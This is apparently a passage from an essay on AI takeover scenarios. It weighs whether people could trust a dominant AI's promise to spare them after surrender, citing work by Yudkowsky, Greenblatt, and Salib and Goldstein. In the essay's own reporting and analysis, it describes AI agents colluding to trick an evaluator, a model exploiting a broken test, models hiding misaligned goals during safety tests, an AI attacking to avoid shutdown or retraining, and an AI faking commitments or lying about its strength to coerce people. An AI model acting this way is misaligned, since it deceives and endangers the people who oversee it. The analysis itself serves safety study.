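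Even if people had read the right program, the AI could later change it or build a successor without the promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues similarly in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a lazy AI might build one that isn't lazy, because that would take the least effort. A promise to spare people would therefore have to cover everything the AI ever builds. People could try to lock the program in place, but while they controlled the lock they would still have power over the AI, so their surrender wouldn't be complete. If they gave up that control too, the AI could change the program. People can check a program best while they still control some of the computers, so they should do it before they surrender.

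Suppose people were 90 percent sure that they had understood the program, 90 percent sure that the AI was running it, and 90 percent sure that it would stay in place. If these three conditions were independent, people would be about 73 percent sure that the AI would keep its promise. If the AI would certainly kill them whenever any of the three failed, the chance of punishment after surrender, *q*, would be about 0.27. This is far from proof, but under the compliance rule it could be enough for them to surrender.

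If people relied on other AIs for the inspection, the inspectors might side with the AI they were inspecting. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports of incidents in 2026, involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to get information for others. Their paper is mainly about this danger and uses cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma to represent collusion between AIs. Opening an AI's program to other AIs could therefore make its promise easier to check, but it could also help the AIs collude against people.

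### Would sparing people be cheap?

People might not need a proof if the AI would leave them alive anyway. Some people argue that it would, because the Earth is a tiny part of a vast solar system. Yudkowsky replies that sparing the Earth would still use some of the AI's resources. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy. For Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, the same share of his wealth would be about $77. Arnault won't give you $77 just because he can afford to. In MIRI's version of the argument, people's survival depends on whether the AI wants them to live, and very little on its wealth.

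Yudkowsky also doubts that an AI would settle for a modest amount of energy. AI companies train their systems on ever harder problems, and this rewards persistence. OpenAI's model o1, for example, once had to break into a program that had failed to start because of an error in the test. The model started the program itself and made it print the answer. If a company built an easygoing AI, that company or a competitor would soon build a more ambitious one.

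Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's notes on deaths from AI takeover, agrees that a powerful AI with no reason to keep people alive would kill them. But he thinks a very weak reason could be enough for it to spare them. Moving people to shelters would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. Greenblatt estimates that the AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it would eventually control. He thought there was about a 70 percent chance that AIs would have some small motive to keep people alive and that this motive would be enough to save people from the expansion.

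One reader objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving up a small share of your resources for it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends all their money on peaches, not 1 percent of it on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, and an AI could care a little about people and still prefer the galaxy. Redwood Research's Greenblatt replied that people often care in a different way. Most wouldn't kill an alien species to gain one more galaxy, however much they could do with it. He thinks an AI could plausibly have some of this respect for those who already exist. Critics answered that such respect is a narrow target, and that human evolution is only one example of how minds develop.

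The central question seems to be how the AI would allocate its resources. The amount needed to spare people matters a great deal if the AI sets aside a small share of its resources for them, but very little if it compares every use of those resources and picks the best. Nobody knows which approach training is more likely to produce.

An outside party could also give the AI a reason to spare people. The AI might expect to meet aliens who would pay for living humans, or it might suspect that it is in a simulation whose makers will reward it for mercy. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* responds to MIRI's Nate Soares, who had argued that decision theory won't save us, and traces the simulation idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. But somebody has to care about people in particular and pay more than anyone who wants something else. Greenblatt admits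 that possible rescuers may have better uses for their resources, but he still gives trade more weight than kindness. In later comments he was less optimistic overall and put the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people at about 35 percent, up from about 25.

If people fight back, as Levin expects, they are unlikely to die passively as a side effect of industrial growth. But people who have surrendered have agreed not to fight back, so industrial growth would become one of the main dangers they faced.

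An AI's mercy might also give people much less than they had hoped for. Greenblatt's estimates of survival include cases where the AI destroys the biosphere and keeps people in a shelter. And if a weak motive can lead an AI to save people, a slight preference for using the Earth for something else could lead it to harm them.

People have more reason to believe a small promise from an AI than a generous one. Letting people merely survive would take almost none of the AI's resources, so an AI with any reason to keep its word could keep that promise. A promise to give them a tenth of its resources would always be tempting to break.

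### Giving the AI something to lose

People could also try to make peace worth more to the AI than betrayal. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue. They argue that people and a capable AI with different goals are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting means trying to destroy or permanently disable the other side. An AI company wants to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals conflict with its own, so the AI has a reason to attack before that happens.

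Salib and Goldstein reject some simpler solutions. Threatening the AI with legal penalties would achieve little, because an AI that expects people to switch it off anyway has little more to fear. This is Schelling's argument, with the AI as the target of the threat. Giving the AI a right not to be switched off wouldn't work, because people can't credibly promise to respect that right as AIs become more capable. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because the party that was destroyed couldn't sue.

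They hope that many small trades will keep the peace. People might, for example, give an AI computing power in return for a cure for a disease. A court can enforce each trade, and the prospect of many more makes peace valuable to both sides. Suppose trade raises what each side gets from mutual peace from 3 points to 7, and the other numbers in the Prisoner's Dilemma stay the same. Attacking a peaceful opponent still brings 5, so peace is now the best response to peace. Attack is still the best response to attack, because it brings 1, while keeping the peace brings 0. Each side should therefore keep the peace if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-three chance of doing so.

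Salib and Goldstein accept that giving AIs rights would not protect people from a powerful enough AI. If an AI could attack while risking almost nothing and had nothing to gain from trade, then "We are dead either way," with or without rights. They think only an extraordinarily powerful AI would fit that description. It would have to win before people could destroy the resources it wanted, and have so much energy and computing power that it never saved anything by paying people to do a job.

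An AI could be strong enough to defeat people and still fall well short of that, so dominance alone doesn't rule out the proposal. Surrender is a bigger problem, because once people have disarmed, only their work gives the AI a reason to keep them. Mohseni argues that this work might be worth less than what they need to live on. Yudkowsky's example is the horses that went to glue factories after cars replaced them. Salib and Goldstein think a capable AI might at least end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors.

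The right to sue also depends on a court that can make the AI pay, and after a total surrender the AI would control the police. For these reasons the proposal is more convincing as a way to avoid an ultimatum than as a guarantee for people who accept one.

Giving AIs property rights also carries a risk, because an AI might use its wealth to become dominant. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons and political influence. They would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely and any general right to privacy, because privacy could hide new abilities. They argue that conflict would come anyway without rights, so at worst rights would delay it. But a delayed war could be much harder for people to win.

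### False promises

An AI could lower *q* by binding itself or by convincing people that it had, and people would surrender just as readily either way. Faking the commitment would often suit the AI better, because a real one rules out things it may later want to do. An honest AI would have a reason to make itself easy to inspect, which a dishonest one would have a reason to fake.

After a total surrender, the AI would have no further targets, so it wouldn't need a reputation for restraint. If countries surrendered one at a time, the AI would have a reason to treat the first ones well until the last had given in. This would reassure the others, but it wouldn't show how the AI would treat any of them afterwards.

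Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested deception between copies of one current model, Kimi K2. The copies wrote programs to play against each other, and each could read its opponent's last program before writing its next one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some of the copies to deceive. Only these copies used feints in their code, and they didn't score much better than their opponents. This suggests that open code limits deception between equals. But people wouldn't be the equals of a dominant AI, and the copies never had to persuade a person.

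Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which leading models used deception and manipulation to pursue goals the researchers had given them, and others in which models hid misaligned goals during safety tests. An AI put through simulated surrenders might likewise behave well only in the simulations, if it could tell them from a real surrender. In the nuclear war games of *AI Arms and Influence*, Claude's signals became a poorer guide to its actions as the stakes rose.

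These experiments are good reasons to want more than an AI's word. But they show very little about a future dominant AI, which might be trained quite differently and could be more honest than today's models or far better at deceiving people.

### When should people yield?

If survival is at stake, people should surrender under the rule even when *p*, the chance of death after defiance, is only slightly higher than *q*, the chance of death after surrender. For example, if they count being killed as a harm of 1,000 and losing their freedom as a harm of 30, they should surrender when *p* is more than 0.03 above *q*. The table uses invented numbers to show how sensitive the choice is.

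| What people believe | *p* | *q* | (*p* − *q*) × 1,000 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance is almost hopeless, and the AI will probably kill them anyway | 0.99 | 0.95 | 40 | Surrender |
| Resistance is almost hopeless, and surrender makes no difference | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | Defy |
| Resistance has a one-in-ten chance, and the AI will probably kill them anyway | 0.90 | 0.95 | −50 | Defy |
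| Resistance has a one-in-ten chance, but the AI's promise has some credibility | 0.90 | 0.80 | 100 | Surrender |

In the first row, people surrender even though they are 95 percent sure that the AI will kill them. This is rational if the numbers are right, because surrender gives them a 5 percent chance of living, compared with 1 percent if they defy the AI.

A 10 percent chance of successful resistance is enough to reverse the choice, because people who surrender give it up for only a 5 percent chance of mercy. Surrender makes sense in the last row only because people have come to believe there is a 20 percent chance that the AI will spare them. If the AI has deceived them and the true chance is still 5 percent, they have halved their chance of survival and lost their freedom as well.

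The AI could get the same result by lying about its strength. If it convinced people that resistance had a 1 percent chance of succeeding instead of 10 percent, they would move from the third row to the first and surrender, even though they trusted its promise no more than before. So people would have to check the threat as carefully as the promise.

The numbers also don't account for time. People who refuse today may be able to surrender next month, after learning more about the AI, but they may never be able to undo a surrender. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the offer stays open and the AI isn't growing stronger too quickly. A coercer usually wants a deadline, for the reasons Schelling gave. But a short deadline leaves people less time to inspect the program, so an AI that really had bound itself would have a reason to give them longer.
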